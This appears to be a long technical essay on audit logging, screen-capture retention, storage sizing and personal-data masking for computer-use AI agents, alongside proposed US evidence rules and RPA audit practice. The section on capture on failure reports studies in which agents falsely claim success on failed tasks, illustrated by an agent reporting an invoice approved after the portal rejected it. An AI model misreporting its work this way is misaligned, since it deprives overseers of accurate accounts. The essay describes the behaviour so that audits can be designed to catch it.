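The judges' committee responsible for the evidence rules has drafted two additions, neither of which is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party, without an expert witness, offers AI output that amounts to expert opinion. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. After public comments, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 but didn't advance it, according to its chair's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The new version would need another round of public comment, and the *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible start date. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

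Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover the frames and clicks, since they record events and don't offer an opinion. It could cover a model's verdict that the run succeeded, or its description of an unlabelled icon the agent clicked. A certificate under Rule 902(13) wouldn't be enough for such output because it covers authenticity and not reliability, according to Furman's report. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts would consider which records the AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

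The second draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes. A supplier who claimed that generative AI had fabricated the recording would first have to present evidence of the fabrication. The company would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough. The committee discussed the draft again on 15 October 2026, but *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that it remains unapproved. The federal courts show little sign of urgency, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a deepfake challenge.

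Brinsa also lists facts that the committee's adviser has suggested could support such a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the record of who held a file, and the absence of the original file when a party offers a processed version. An operator that keeps only a compressed video and deletes the original frames could face a challenge on the last ground. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI. Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to change 1,200 to 1,020 on a displayed web page and then take a genuine screenshot. A challenge to that image would fall under the existing rules.

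## What the audit trails of software robots show

Many companies already use software robots to click through business applications, a practice called robotic process automation (RPA), and they keep audit logs of this work. The robots use the same screens as a computer-use agent, but each one follows a script that a person wrote.

### How a software robot works

A developer breaks a task into steps, such as typing a figure or clicking a button. Each step identifies its target by a selector, a locator such as `window "Payments portal" > button "Approve"`. The robot searches the screen's structure for a matching control, so the button can move without breaking the script. If nothing matches, the robot raises an exception, an error that stops the job unless the script handles it.

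A central controller stores the scripts, starts jobs on chosen machines and assigns work from a queue. UiPath, a maker of RPA software, calls its controller Orchestrator. Each item in the queue is a transaction, such as one invoice to correct, and a single job may process hundreds.

A script for the invoices might contain these steps:

```
Correct invoices, version 2.4.1

1  open the invoice named in the queue item
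2  set text box "Amount" to the figure in the queue item
3  raise an exception if "Amount" shows any other figure
4  click button "Approve"
5  raise an exception if "Approved" doesn't appear within 10 seconds
```

### What the controller logs

UiPath's *Log fields* lists what each entry contains, including the robot, the machine, the user account, and the script and its version. Separate entries mark the start and end of each transaction. Combined and simplified, the record for invoice 4471 might read:

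```
robotName                 AP-Robot-03
machineName               FIN-VM-12
windowsIdentity           svc-ap-robot
processName               Correct invoices
processVersion            2.4.1
jobId                     7f1c
queueName                 Invoice corrections
transactionID             88213
transactionStatus         Successful
processingExceptionType   none
```

If a transaction fails, the log records the type of exception and the reason. UiPath's debugging entries also name each step and its state. Microsoft's *Configure desktop flow logs* describes a similar log for Power Automate, its RPA product. At its most detailed setting, that log includes every condition and loop in the script and takes up roughly 3 KB per action.

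UiPath's standard fields don't include the invoice number. The developer can add it as a custom field, or an auditor can look up transaction 88213 in the queue. A script can't use custom fields to overwrite the robot's name, the job number or the script version, but UiPath doesn't list the user account as protected in this way. An agent's harness should set all of these fields itself, so that nothing the model writes can change them.

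### How auditors use the logs

Auditors want to know whether someone approved the script before it ran. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide for US government agencies, recommends a design document that sets out each robot's steps. A developer builds the robot and tests it with a separate tester, and the employee who used to do the task checks the results. An administrator with no access to the development system then puts the robot into service. Later changes need a formal request and approval. For programmes with 5 to 20 robots in service, the guide also suggests keeping a record of how the approved robot works, either as a narrated video or as a detailed written procedure.

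*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) gives similar advice for companies. It also recommends keeping an inventory of all robots that run without a person present and a log of runs that depart from the schedule.

The version number lets an auditor test these controls. The auditor lists every version that processed invoices during the year and asks for the change request, test results and approval for each. If version 2.4.2 went into use on 9 June and nobody approved it until 12 June, an unapproved script handled three days of invoices. If the same person wrote and released it, the company also failed to separate those duties.

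Auditors also reconcile the transactions that the robot processed with those the business system posted. Suppose the controller lists 491 successful transactions and the portal shows 491 approvals by the robot's account. The totals would match even if the robot had approved one invoice twice and missed another, so the auditor compares individual invoices:

| Invoice | Controller's log | Portal's history | Possible explanation |
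|---|---|---|---|
| 4470 | Successful | Approved once | The records agree |
| 4471 | Successful | Awaiting approval | The page showed "Approved" before the server saved the change |
| 4472 | Failed | Approved once | The robot raised an exception after the approval had gone through |
| 4473 | Successful | Approved twice | The queue contained the invoice twice |
| 4474 | No entry | Approved once | Someone used the robot's account outside the controller |

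Invoice 4472 needs attention quickly, because an automatic retry could pay the supplier again.

All of this depends on someone reading the logs. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that set up the Community of Practice, required the staff who ran its robots to review their logs every week. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) found that these staff had never had access to the logs. GSA, which had 119 active robots in December 2022, had also skipped the required annual reviews and never built the monitoring meant to detect a robot handling more data than it should.

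Managers told the inspectors that many of the requirements were unrealistic, and in February 2023 GSA removed all three from its policy. The inspectors were testing compliance and reported no damage by a robot. GSA responded that its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed.

### Why a short log is enough for a script

A reader with the log entry and version 2.4.1 of the script can work out almost everything the robot did to invoice 4471. It entered the figure from the queue, checked the field, clicked a button named "Approve" and found the word "Approved" on the page. The Federal RPA Community of Practice considers robots a lower compliance risk than people because they "can only do what they are programmed to do".

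A reader can infer less from the version number when a script has many branches, so a log of conditions is useful. A change to the portal can also change the result of an existing step. If a redesigned page contains two buttons named "Approve", the selector may match the wrong one. According to Microsoft, Power Automate's log has entry types for requests to repair a selector during an unattended run. After a repair, the robot may click a control that the approved script doesn't describe.

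These are exceptions for a script, but an agent chooses every action at run time. Its version identifies the model, instructions and harness, but the same version can approve an invoice in one run and ask a person for help in the next. An entry such as "agent version 12, invoice 4471, successful" does not show whether the agent corrected the amount before approving the invoice, or whether it changed other invoices. The log therefore needs to include every observation, every action the agent requested and what the harness did with each request.

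Approving an agent also provides less assurance than approving a script, because the approver can read all of a script's steps but only an agent's instructions and the results of its test runs. An auditor who finds the approval still has to examine a sample of real runs to find out what the agent did.

### Microsoft's shared tables

Microsoft stores the records of its computer-use agents and its scripted robots in the same tables in Dataverse, the database behind its business tools. Microsoft says the `flowsession` table stores information generated when a Power Automate script runs, and now lists `Cua`, short for computer-using agent, among the triggers for a run.

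An administrator can have a scripted robot's individual actions recorded in a second table, `flowlog`, by choosing the newer of two log formats. Copilot Studio's computer-use logs use both tables, plus a third for attached files. The `flowlog` table has the entry type `DesktopFlowRunAction` for scripted steps and four types for agents: `CuaStartSession`, `CuaReasoningStep`, `CuaWaitOrCompleteSession` and `CuaHumanInTheLoopRequest`.

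An auditor can therefore search the records of robots and agents in one place. The agents' entries also have a column for the work-queue item, which could link each action to a transaction, although an operator should check that agent runs fill it in. Because the tables were designed for scripts, `flowsession` has a column for the process version, but neither table has a separate column for the model or harness version. An operator may have to put these in a general-purpose field or store them elsewhere.

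### Transaction numbers, accounts and versions for agents

The transaction number is probably the most useful feature to copy. The harness can give the agent one queue item at a time and attach that item's transaction number to every observation, action and network request until the item is closed. If the agent handles several invoices in one run, the harness should check that the invoice number on the page matches the transaction, because the agent may have opened the wrong invoice.

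Reconciliation then works much as it does for robots, but the auditor should examine every change made under the agent's account, including those unrelated to invoices. Under a robot's account, a portal entry with no matching transaction suggests that someone misused the account, but under an agent's account it may be a side effect, such as the change to the supplier's automatic approval setting.

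This requires a separate account for each agent, and the owners of the business systems need to know about it. GSA's inspectors checked the security plans of 16 systems that its robots used. Ten of the plans failed to list and authorise the robots' accounts, and seven didn't mention robots at all.

Versioning has to cover everything that can change the agent's behaviour:

```
agent version    12
model            exact version name
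instructions     version 8
harness          version 3.2.0
permissions      payments portal, approvals up to 5,000
```

A change to any line should create a new agent version, with new tests and an approver who didn't write the change. This includes changes to the instructions, since deleting "ask a person if the page shows a warning" could affect payments as much as deleting a step from a script. A company may be tempted to skip this process for instructions because anyone can edit a sentence in seconds.

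### Capture on failure

Operators of software robots often keep the fullest record only when something goes wrong. UiPath can save the last three minutes of video from a failed job, or from a job with a failed transaction. Video is off by default, and the company recommends recording all jobs only for short periods, to investigate odd behaviour. UiPath's screenshot option covers the 40 seconds before a failure by default, with an image every half second.

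Power Automate can keep the action log only for runs that have an error, and those logs include the successful steps as well as the failed one. It also takes a screenshot when a run fails, though Microsoft's *Prevent capturing screenshots when flow runs fail* explains how administrators can turn this off to protect confidential data. In September, Microsoft's *View unattended run video logs in portal* (2026) announced that video of the last moments before a failure would be available centrally, so users would no longer have to retrieve it from the robot's machine.

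All these features depend on the software detecting the failure, which doesn't always happen, even with robots. *Media Recording Not Working*, a troubleshooting post on UiPath's forum, warns that robots built with a common template will probably leave no recording, because the template catches exceptions and the job ends normally. UiPath's option to record failed transactions should help, since a transaction can fail even when the job finishes.

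An agent can fail without raising an exception. Suppose the portal rejects the approval with the message "Amount differs from purchase order", but the agent reports that it has approved the invoice. The run ends as a success, so the recorder discards the video that contains the message.

Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents that explicitly signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8% of their failures on AppWorld, the simulated set of applications. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models within each benchmark. It was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after little exploration, so false reports may be particularly likely in routine invoice work. According to *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents that operate screens make this mistake when they go through a plausible series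 of steps and declare success without checking the saved state or the exported file.

Some agents fail more visibly. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) sorted 3,037 failed runs of nine browser agents by type of failure. The six text-based agents usually stopped with the task unfinished. For the three that worked only through the graphical interface, between 33% and 72% of failures ended without the agent reporting completion, for example after repeated actions. Capture on failure would keep these runs if the harness counts running out of steps as a failure.

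Three minutes of video may also be too little for an agent. A script usually stops near the step that failed, but an agent can type the wrong amount and continue for half an hour, so the operator needs to keep the recording of the whole run.

Capture on failure can still work if something other than the agent determines whether the run succeeded. The harness records everything, looks up invoice 4471 in the portal's history, and marks the transaction as failed unless it finds an approval for 1,020. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores some shopping tasks for screen-operating agents in a similar way, using the cart and the order-confirmation page instead of the agent's report. Some mistakes leave nothing in the portal to check, so the operator should also keep runs in which the harness blocked an action, a warning appeared or the agent asked a person for help.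 A random sample of the remaining runs would help the operator estimate how many failures these rules miss.

The check also has to happen before the recording expires. On UiPath's Enterprise plans, videos of successful jobs are available for seven days, and Copilot Studio's advanced logs last seven days by default. A company that reconciles its invoices once a month could discover that invoice 4471 was never approved when the recording is already gone.

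## Storage volume and capture frequency

Seven days is a short time in which to discover a mistake, but keeping every screenshot for longer takes a lot of storage. A rough estimate needs five numbers:

```
volume = agents × hours per day × captures per hour × size per capture × days kept

agents               1,000
hours per day        8
captures per hour    720       one every 5 seconds
size per capture     400 KB    assumed
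days kept            180
```

With these assumptions, one agent produces 288 MB an hour and the whole fleet produces 2.3 TB a day, or about 415 TB over 180 days. After that the total stays level, because the company deletes the oldest day of recordings each time it adds a new one. If the agents worked around the clock, the total would be three times as large.

The size per capture is the least certain number. Anthropic recommends starting with screenshots of 1280 × 720 pixels, and 400 KB is plausible for a busy page at that resolution. A plain form may need much less, and a page of photographs much more.

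The recording system also has to keep up with the incoming data. A thousand agents that each send 400 KB every five seconds produce 640 megabits a second. In an example from Citrix, a typical recording server processes about 5 megabits a second, and Citrix advises using only half that capacity so the server can absorb busy periods.

### Planning figures from human sessions

Vendors of session recording for human administrators publish their own planning figures. Broadcom's *Sizing recommendations for PAM session recording storage file system* suggests about 1 MB a minute for web sessions, 0.5 MB for remote desktops and 0.005 MB for command lines. PrivX's *Session Recording and Playback*, from the documentation of an access gateway made by the company SSH, gives about 100 MB an hour for ordinary administration on a remote desktop and several gigabytes for full-screen video. Akeyless' *Storage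 and Recording Capacity* gives wide ranges. Applied to the same fleet over 180 days, the figures come to:

| Source | Type of session | Planning figure | Fleet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Command line | 0.005 MB a minute | 0.4 TB |
| Broadcom | Remote desktop | 0.5 MB a minute | 43 TB |
| Broadcom | Web | 1 MB a minute | 86 TB |
| PrivX | Remote desktop, ordinary administration | 100 MB an hour | 144 TB |
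| Akeyless | Web | 100 MB to 1.2 GB an hour | 144 to 1,728 TB |
| Akeyless | Remote desktop | 150 MB to 1.5 GB an hour | 216 to 2,160 TB |

The highest figure for a remote desktop is 50 times the lowest, probably in large part because the size of a recording depends so much on what is on the screen. Broadcom's support team recorded sessions of about three minutes at 1920 × 1080. A black screen took 71 KB, reading Wikipedia took 3.6 MB, and scrolling through pictures took 224 MB.

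These figures may not apply to agents. An agent's screen often doesn't change for several seconds while the model chooses an action, which keeps video files small. But an agent takes no breaks, and it may open pages faster than a person could read them. PrivX's figure doesn't apply to a recorder that saves screenshots, because PrivX stores the data stream that draws the remote screen.

There is some evidence that agents' screens change less. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StreamEmbed*, collected 184 hours of screenshots, taken every five seconds, from two people and an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol. Their indexing program saves time by skipping areas that haven't changed since the previous screenshot. This cut processing time by 42% for the agent, compared with 34% and 28% for the two people. (The agent's recordings were also longer, which favours the method because it starts afresh with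 each recording.)

An operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring. Akeyless recommends recording three to five typical sessions of each type, taking the 75th percentile of their hourly sizes and adding 20–30%. A larger sample would be safer for agents, because total storage depends on the average, and a few runs through pages of photographs can raise the average above the 75th percentile.

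### Why video can be smaller than stills

A separate screenshot stores the whole screen even if only the cursor has moved since the last one. A video stores occasional complete images, called keyframes, and mostly just the differences in between. This works well for screens. Ko and colleagues divided screen recordings into small blocks and found that 67–77% of the blocks either repeated a neighbouring block or hadn't changed since the previous capture, compared with 6–19% in ordinary camera footage.

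Suppose the changes between two captures of the invoice page take up 20 KB on average, and the recorder stores one keyframe a minute:

```
separate stills    12 × 400 KB                = 4.8 MB a minute
video              1 × 400 KB + 11 × 20 KB    = 0.62 MB a minute
```

The video is about an eighth of the size of the stills, close to Broadcom's figure for remote desktops. A higher frame rate adds little to the file size while the screen is unchanged, so continuous video can take less space than stills and also show what happened between them.

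Using fewer keyframes makes the file smaller still. Broadcom has seen this shrink some remote-desktop recordings to about half their size. Searching is slower, though, because the player has to go back to the last keyframe and apply every change since then. Damage also lasts longer, since one lost change can spoil the picture until the next keyframe. Citrix leaves keyframes out of its files altogether, which probably explains why its damaged recordings play only up to the first missing piece.

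### How much space text takes

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes an audit log that adds a record whenever information moves between the model's input, the agent's memory and the outside world. Each record takes about 512 bytes and points to the full content, which the operator stores elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that a run with a thousand such transfers would produce about half a megabyte of records. Archiving the full screenshots as well would take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes.

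The records can't replace the images, however, because nobody can rebuild a screenshot from the hash in a record. Shah and Kathrotia suggest storing cropped areas or only the differences between frames.

A readable action log takes up much less space than screenshots. At the 3 KB per action given in Microsoft's *Desktop flow action logs configuration*, a log of 1,000 actions takes up about 3 MB, while a 400 KB screenshot of each action would take up 400 MB in total.

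### Ways to capture less

Every way of reducing the number or size of the images can lose important information. The next table assumes that the agent performs 360 actions an hour, 10 of which are approvals or payments.

| Method | Images per agent-hour | Possible loss on the invoice page |
|---|---|---|
| One every 5 seconds | 288 MB | A message that lasts two seconds, with a 60% chance of missing it |
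| One every 30 seconds | 48 MB | The same message, with a 93% chance of missing it |
| One after each action | 144 MB | A warning that comes and goes while the model is working |
| Before and after each approval or payment | 8 MB | The moment when the agent opened the wrong invoice |
| All captures from a random 5% of runs | 14 MB on average | The whole run for invoice 4471, with a 95% chance of missing it |
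| Half the width and height | About 72 MB | The decimal point in the amount |
| Only when the screen changes | Depends on the page | A tick in a small box |
| Near-duplicates removed | Depends on the page | The frame in which one digit changed |
| Images deleted after a week, text kept | 288 MB for the first week | A figure in a scanned purchase order |

A recorder that captures only on change will miss small changes if its threshold is too high. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (2026) describes a harness that samples the screen about three times a second between actions, so that the agent doesn't miss a dialog or a video. It skips a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last saved frame. On a 1280 × 720 screen, 1% is 9,216 pixels, while ticking a 16 × 16 checkbox changes at most 256, so the harness would probably skip both the automatic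 approval box and the corrected amount. A recorder for audits needs a much lower threshold, at least around the last click.

By default, the recorder in *Work2Skill* may capture a frame after a click, drag, completed scroll, keyboard shortcut or change of window, and it leaves at least half a second between captures. It can also reject a frame that shows too little change. A pause in typing may trigger a capture once the user has produced eight characters or input events, so a four-digit amount could be too short to trigger one. The recorder logs why it accepted or rejected each capture, and an audit recorder should do the same.

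Removing exact duplicate screenshots is safe as long as the log keeps an entry for every capture. Bernstein stores identical screenshots once, under their shared hash. If a recorder deleted the entries too, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the screen had stayed the same for 40 seconds or the recorder had stopped. Exact matching often saves little space, because a clock on the screen makes otherwise identical screenshots differ.

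Cropping screenshots saves space but can remove context needed to understand an action. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents a compact memory of past screens by keeping only a tight crop of the area where each action took effect. A crop around the Approve button would leave out a warning already at the top of the page, and perhaps the invoice number.

Ko and colleagues measured how well a model could search stored screens for the answers to questions about past tasks. On one person's history, the model's first ten results included 81.4% of the relevant recordings when the images measured 1280 × 720, but 65.0% when they measured 320 × 180. Across all three histories, searches averaged 74.1% with images and 64.0% with extracted text. The text mixed the answer with menu labels and words from other windows, and didn't show which option the user had selected. A saved accessibility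 tree would often preserve the selected option, but not the contents of a scanned document.

### Retention settings and size limits

Copilot Studio keeps advanced logs for seven days by default, but administrators can extend this to almost 64 years or keep the logs forever. The logs use the customer's Dataverse capacity, which Microsoft divides into database, log and file storage. At 2.3 TB a day, seven days of screenshots from the example fleet would take 16 TB. The "Data without screenshots" setting avoids most of this storage, but the advanced logs then contain click coordinates without the images to plot them on.

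AWS's *Session management*, written for the preview release of AgentCore, gives a 30-day limit for session data. Sessions end after 15 minutes by default and can last up to eight hours. AWS sends the recordings in compressed batches to the customer's own storage, so the customer presumably decides when to delete them. PrivX keeps its logs indefinitely and lets the customer set a separate retention period for the much larger recordings.

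Bernstein instead limits the total size of a run's screenshots, by default to 64 MiB, which is enough for 167 screenshots at 400 KB each. Because it takes one before each action, an agent that acts every ten seconds would reach the limit after about 28 minutes. Bernstein then raises an error, so the operator knows that the run reached the limit.

A hard cap is risky because the most important action often comes last. An agent usually finds the invoice, reads it and corrects the amount before it clicks Approve. A run that is going badly also reaches the cap sooner, because the agent repeats steps or visits unrelated pages. The record could then contain half an hour of failed searches and no image of the approval. Overwriting the oldest images would save the approval but could delete the image of the agent typing the wrong amount.

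Work2Skill limits each session to 64 frames by default, but exempts required frames, such as those at the start and end, and any that the user marks. A harness could exempt approvals, payments and error messages in the same way, and capture routine frames less often as it nears the limit. If no space is left, the harness should pause the agent before the next approval.

### A schedule for the invoice agent

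A tiered schedule keeps small or important records for a long time and bulky ones briefly. This example assumes that all 1,000 agents do similar work, with 360 actions and 10 approvals an hour:

| Part of the record | Volume per day | Retention | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, page text and accessibility trees, at 20 KB per action | 58 GB | 1 year | 21 TB |
| The image the model received before each action | 1,152 GB | 35 days | 40 TB |
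| Continuous video, at 0.5 MB a minute | 240 GB | 7 days | 2 TB |
| Four frames around each approval | 128 GB | 1 year | 47 TB |
| All images and video from 5% of runs | 70 GB | 1 year | 25 TB |
| **Total** | | | **135 TB** |

Keeping a screenshot every five seconds for a year would take 841 TB, about six times as much. The total is slightly too high because it counts some images twice.

The 35 days give the company time to finish its monthly reconciliation before the model's images expire. The longest period is a year because a supplier who complains six months after a run would just miss a 180-day limit. (Data protection law may require the company to delete some of this material sooner.)

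The four frames are the image the model received, a fresh capture just before the click, one soon after it, and one when the result should have appeared. The 5% consists of runs with a warning, a blocked action, a request for help or a failed check against the portal, plus a random sample. The company has to run that check within seven days, or the video will be deleted before anyone knows it is needed.

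The program that deletes old files should first check whether the run has passed reconciliation and whether anyone has disputed the invoice. It should keep each image's hash, timestamp and reason for deletion. This keeps the hash chain intact, although nobody can check a deleted image against it. If two runs share a stored image, the program must keep the file until both runs' retention periods have ended.

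If the portal displayed the warning "Amount differs from purchase order" during the run for invoice 4471, the company would still have the complete recording six months later. Without a warning or another reason to keep the whole run, it would have only the text and the four frames around the approval. If the supplier then argued that a scanned purchase order on an earlier page showed 1,200, the company would no longer have the image of that page to check.

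## Masking personal data in screen captures

The screenshots that the company keeps show more than invoice 4471. One may also include a chat notification about a colleague's sick leave, the invoices of twelve other suppliers, the titles of open tabs and a home address that the browser filled in automatically, none of which the agent needed. *CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent that has to send a beach photo to Bob and whose screenshots also capture other people's messages, private pictures and file names.

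*PixelLeak*, which the security company Glow published in September 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had posted publicly on GitHub, a site where developers store and review code. The images came from developers at 343 organisations (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). The developers had asked the agents to prove that interface changes worked, and reviewers needed to see the screen before and after each change. GitHub accepts image uploads for reviews only through the browser, but the agents worked from a command line, so they put the images in public repositories, which anyone can open.

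In one case, the images contained a utility company's billing records and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer whose employee had run the agent. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so a company that checked only its official account would have missed them. Automatic scanners help little because they search only text for passwords and personal data.

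These images came from ordinary development work, but an archive of agent sessions contains much more of the same kind of material. WorkComposer, which captures employees' screens every three to five minutes, left its images in unsecured cloud storage, according to Gizmodo's *An Employee Surveillance Company Leaked Over 21 Million Screenshots Online*.

### Three places to mask

Masking means covering, replacing or removing parts of a capture so that nobody can read the data in them. An operator can do this at three points:

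| Where the operator masks | Who no longer sees the data | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model receives the screen | The model provider, and anyone who reads the stored model input | The harness, which handles the original |
| Before storage | Reviewers, and anyone who steals the archive | The model provider, which has already received the data |
| At viewing | Ordinary reviewers | Anyone who obtains the stored files |

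Masking captures when they are viewed is the easiest to correct, because the original is still stored. It offers no protection if the company leaves the stored files unsecured, as WorkComposer did. Masking before storage would help in that case, but a mistake can destroy evidence.

Masking screenshots before the model receives them offers the widest protection, but it also changes what the agent can do. If a mask hides the supplier's name on an invoice, the agent may be unable to tell whether it has opened the right one.

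### Finding what to cover

On a web page, the most reliable method is to hide elements by rule. The operator writes a rule such as "mask every text box named Account number", and the recorder finds the matching element in the DOM. The browser also supplies the element's position, so the recorder can cover the same area in the screenshot. On the screen from the earlier coordinate example, the conversion would be:

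```
on the page                (760, 300), 240 × 32 CSS pixels
on the physical screen     (1520, 780), 480 × 64
on the model's image       (760, 390), 240 × 32
```

A program that didn't allow for the browser's toolbar would place the cover 90 pixels too high and leave the number visible. The recorder also has to read the position and take the screenshot at almost the same moment, in case the page scrolls in between. If the portal renames the field to "IBAN", the rule stops working without raising an error.

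Rules can't find a name in a scanned purchase order, a remote desktop or a notification drawn by the operating system. For these, a program can run text recognition on the image and search the result for patterns such as email addresses and card numbers, but names have no recognisable format to search for. An image detector trained on many labelled screenshots instead draws boxes directly around areas that probably contain personal data.

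*ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) compared such tools in three tests. The text test used 422 short strings of the kind found on a desktop, such as window titles and entries from accessibility trees. The image test used 221 screenshots, 190 of which contained personal data that each tool had to locate. In the third test, agents worked through 25 recorded tasks whose screens contained four invented personal details each, and then had to summarise what they had found or propose a next step.

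| Tool | Found all personal data in a text | Located all personal data in a screenshot | Repeated none of it in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.0% | 4.2% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.7% | 3.2% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.8% | 2.1% | 36% |
| Google Cloud DLP | 37.7% | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Microsoft Presidio | 35.4% | 0.5% | Not tested |
| Pattern matching, with text recognition for images | 33.9% | 2.6% | Not tested |
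| Small detector trained on screenshots | Not tested | 95.3% | Not tested |

The general models recognised personal data well in text but rarely gave its exact position in an image. The commercial products, Google Cloud DLP and Microsoft Presidio, did little better on text than simple pattern matching. Beaumont explains that they were built for documents such as support tickets, so their categories don't cover fragments of window titles.

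The image scores measure how closely a box matches the true area, which is different from whether it hides the data. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true area was at least 30% of the area the two covered together. Suppose a name measures 100 × 20 pixels. A 200 × 40 box that hides the whole name scores only 25% and fails. A box over the left 40% of the name scores 40% and passes, although most of the name is still visible. Some of the general models' failed boxes may therefore have hidden the data, and some of the detector's correct boxes may have left it readable.

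The detector's 95.3% is also close to a best case. The screenshots were synthetic, and the detector had trained on other images from the same generator, with the same page templates and lists of names. Beaumont, whose company sells screen-recording software, expects a smaller gap on real screens. Newer models have since replaced the three general models. The third test had only 25 tasks, so its results are rough. GPT-5.5's true rate, for instance, could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 80%.

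General models also struggled to locate personal data in a second benchmark, which used real screens. For *GUIGuard-Bench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 241 agent runs on Android and desktop systems and had people mark the private areas in all 4,080 screenshots. Eight models could tell whether an Android screenshot contained anything private with an average accuracy of 89.0%. But they found only 52.9% of the individual private items on Android and 13.5% on desktop screens, which are denser. Operators of desktop agents should be especially cautious about relying on a general model for masking.

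Detection speed also matters. Beaumont's detector takes about 285 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and 7 on a recent Apple chip. The example fleet of 1,000 agents, each captured every five seconds, produces 200 images a second. At the slower speed, this would need about 57 detectors running at once. Video is harder still, because it may have 25 frames a second, and a name may be readable if the detector misses it in just one frame.

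### Covers, blurs and placeholders

Once the recorder has found an area containing personal data, it has to hide the contents. A solid cover replaces every pixel, so nobody can recover the data from the covered area. The recorder must save the result as one flat image, because someone could remove a cover stored in a separate layer. A blur or mosaic only mixes neighbouring pixels, so the result still depends on what was underneath. Someone who knows the font could recover a four-digit amount by blurring every possible amount and looking for the closest match.

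Wang and colleagues gave masked screenshots to two models and asked them to list any private content they could still read or infer. The table gives the share of private items that each model failed to recover:

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Solid black | 93.4% | 98.1% |
| Mosaic | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| Random blocks | 88.2% | 87.1% |
| Replacement text | 81.2% | 87.4% |

The models recovered some items even with solid black covers because the people who marked the private areas had missed those items. Mosaic did slightly better than black, but the test didn't include an attack designed to reverse mosaic. For account numbers and passwords, a solid cover is the safer choice.

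Placeholders keep more of the meaning than black bars do. The recorder replaces each name with a label such as `[PERSON_1]` and uses the same label for that person throughout the run. A reviewer can then read that `[PERSON_1]` entered the invoice and `[PERSON_2]` approved it. Black bars would hide whether one person had done both, which an auditor checking the separation of duties wants to know.

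The labels should look artificial. The published part of GUIGuard-Bench always uses the name "Tim Bench" for the account holder, which works for research, but in a dispute a reader could mistake an invented name for a real one. The company also has to decide how long a label stays with a person. If Khan is `[PERSON_1]` in every run for a year, anyone with the archive can follow Khan's work from day to day and may well guess who `[PERSON_1]` is. New labels for each run prevent this, but they make it harder to investigate several runs together. In either case, the table that links labels to names is personal data and needs the same protection as the originals.

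### What masking costs the agent

Wang and colleagues measured how masking affects planning by having seven models plan each step of a recorded run twice, once from the original screenshots and once from masked ones. A judge model rated how consistent the two plans were on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means mostly consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest at 2.83, while the three small models built for operating screens scored between 0.55 and 1.78. The masking method mattered less than the model, with averages ranging from 1.79 for replacement text to 2.11 for random blocks.

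Masking also made clicks less accurate. On 970 Android screenshots, Claude's clicks landed on the right target 96.5% of the time without masking and 70.6% with black covers. Part of this drop is presumably because the covers hid data that the task required.

Both tests used recorded screenshots, so they don't show how many tasks an agent would complete. CAPED tries to limit the loss by hiding only what the task doesn't need, and its developers tested it with a working agent. It is designed to run on the phone, before anything goes to the remote model:

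1. A small local model reads the instruction and lists what the agent needs. For "Send a message to Bob in WhatsApp", the list contains the app, the name Bob and the fact that Bob is a person.
2. The open app determines what CAPED hides by default. It shows a settings page in full, hides the pictures in a photo gallery, and hides both text and pictures in a list of messages.
3. CAPED divides the screenshot into text, icons and pictures, and uncovers those that match the task.
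4. It sends the masked screenshot to the remote model with a version of the instruction that contains placeholders instead of names.

Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks and asked a judge model which ones it could infer from the screenshots. They gave sensitive facts more weight, left out facts that the task required, and counted only runs in which the agent succeeded:

| Protection | Weighted share of private facts exposed | Tasks completed |
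|---|---|---|
| None | 0.766 | 24 of 28 |
| Names and other text replaced | 0.752 | 24 of 28 |
| CAPED without the list of what the task needs | 0.028 | 9 of 28 |
| Full CAPED | 0.268 | 25 of 28 |

Replacing text barely helped because the pictures still revealed personal information. For example, while an agent was looking for sunglasses in a shopping app, recommendations for baby products revealed a pregnancy. Hiding nearly everything on the screen protected this information but prevented the agent from completing most tasks.

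On AndroidWorld, a broader benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 66.4% to 55.2% with CAPED. Often the altered screenshot sent the agent down a different path or made it run out of steps, and some failures came from the test environment. A covered button that the agent needed was seldom the main cause. CAPED also added about 2.3 seconds to each step, which lengthens the gap between the screenshot and the click.

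CAPED treats a screen it doesn't recognise as public, which is another weakness that matters for business software. This happened in 45% of the AndroidWorld steps that the researchers could check. An unfamiliar payments portal could therefore reach the model with nothing masked. A stricter default would be safer, but the agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

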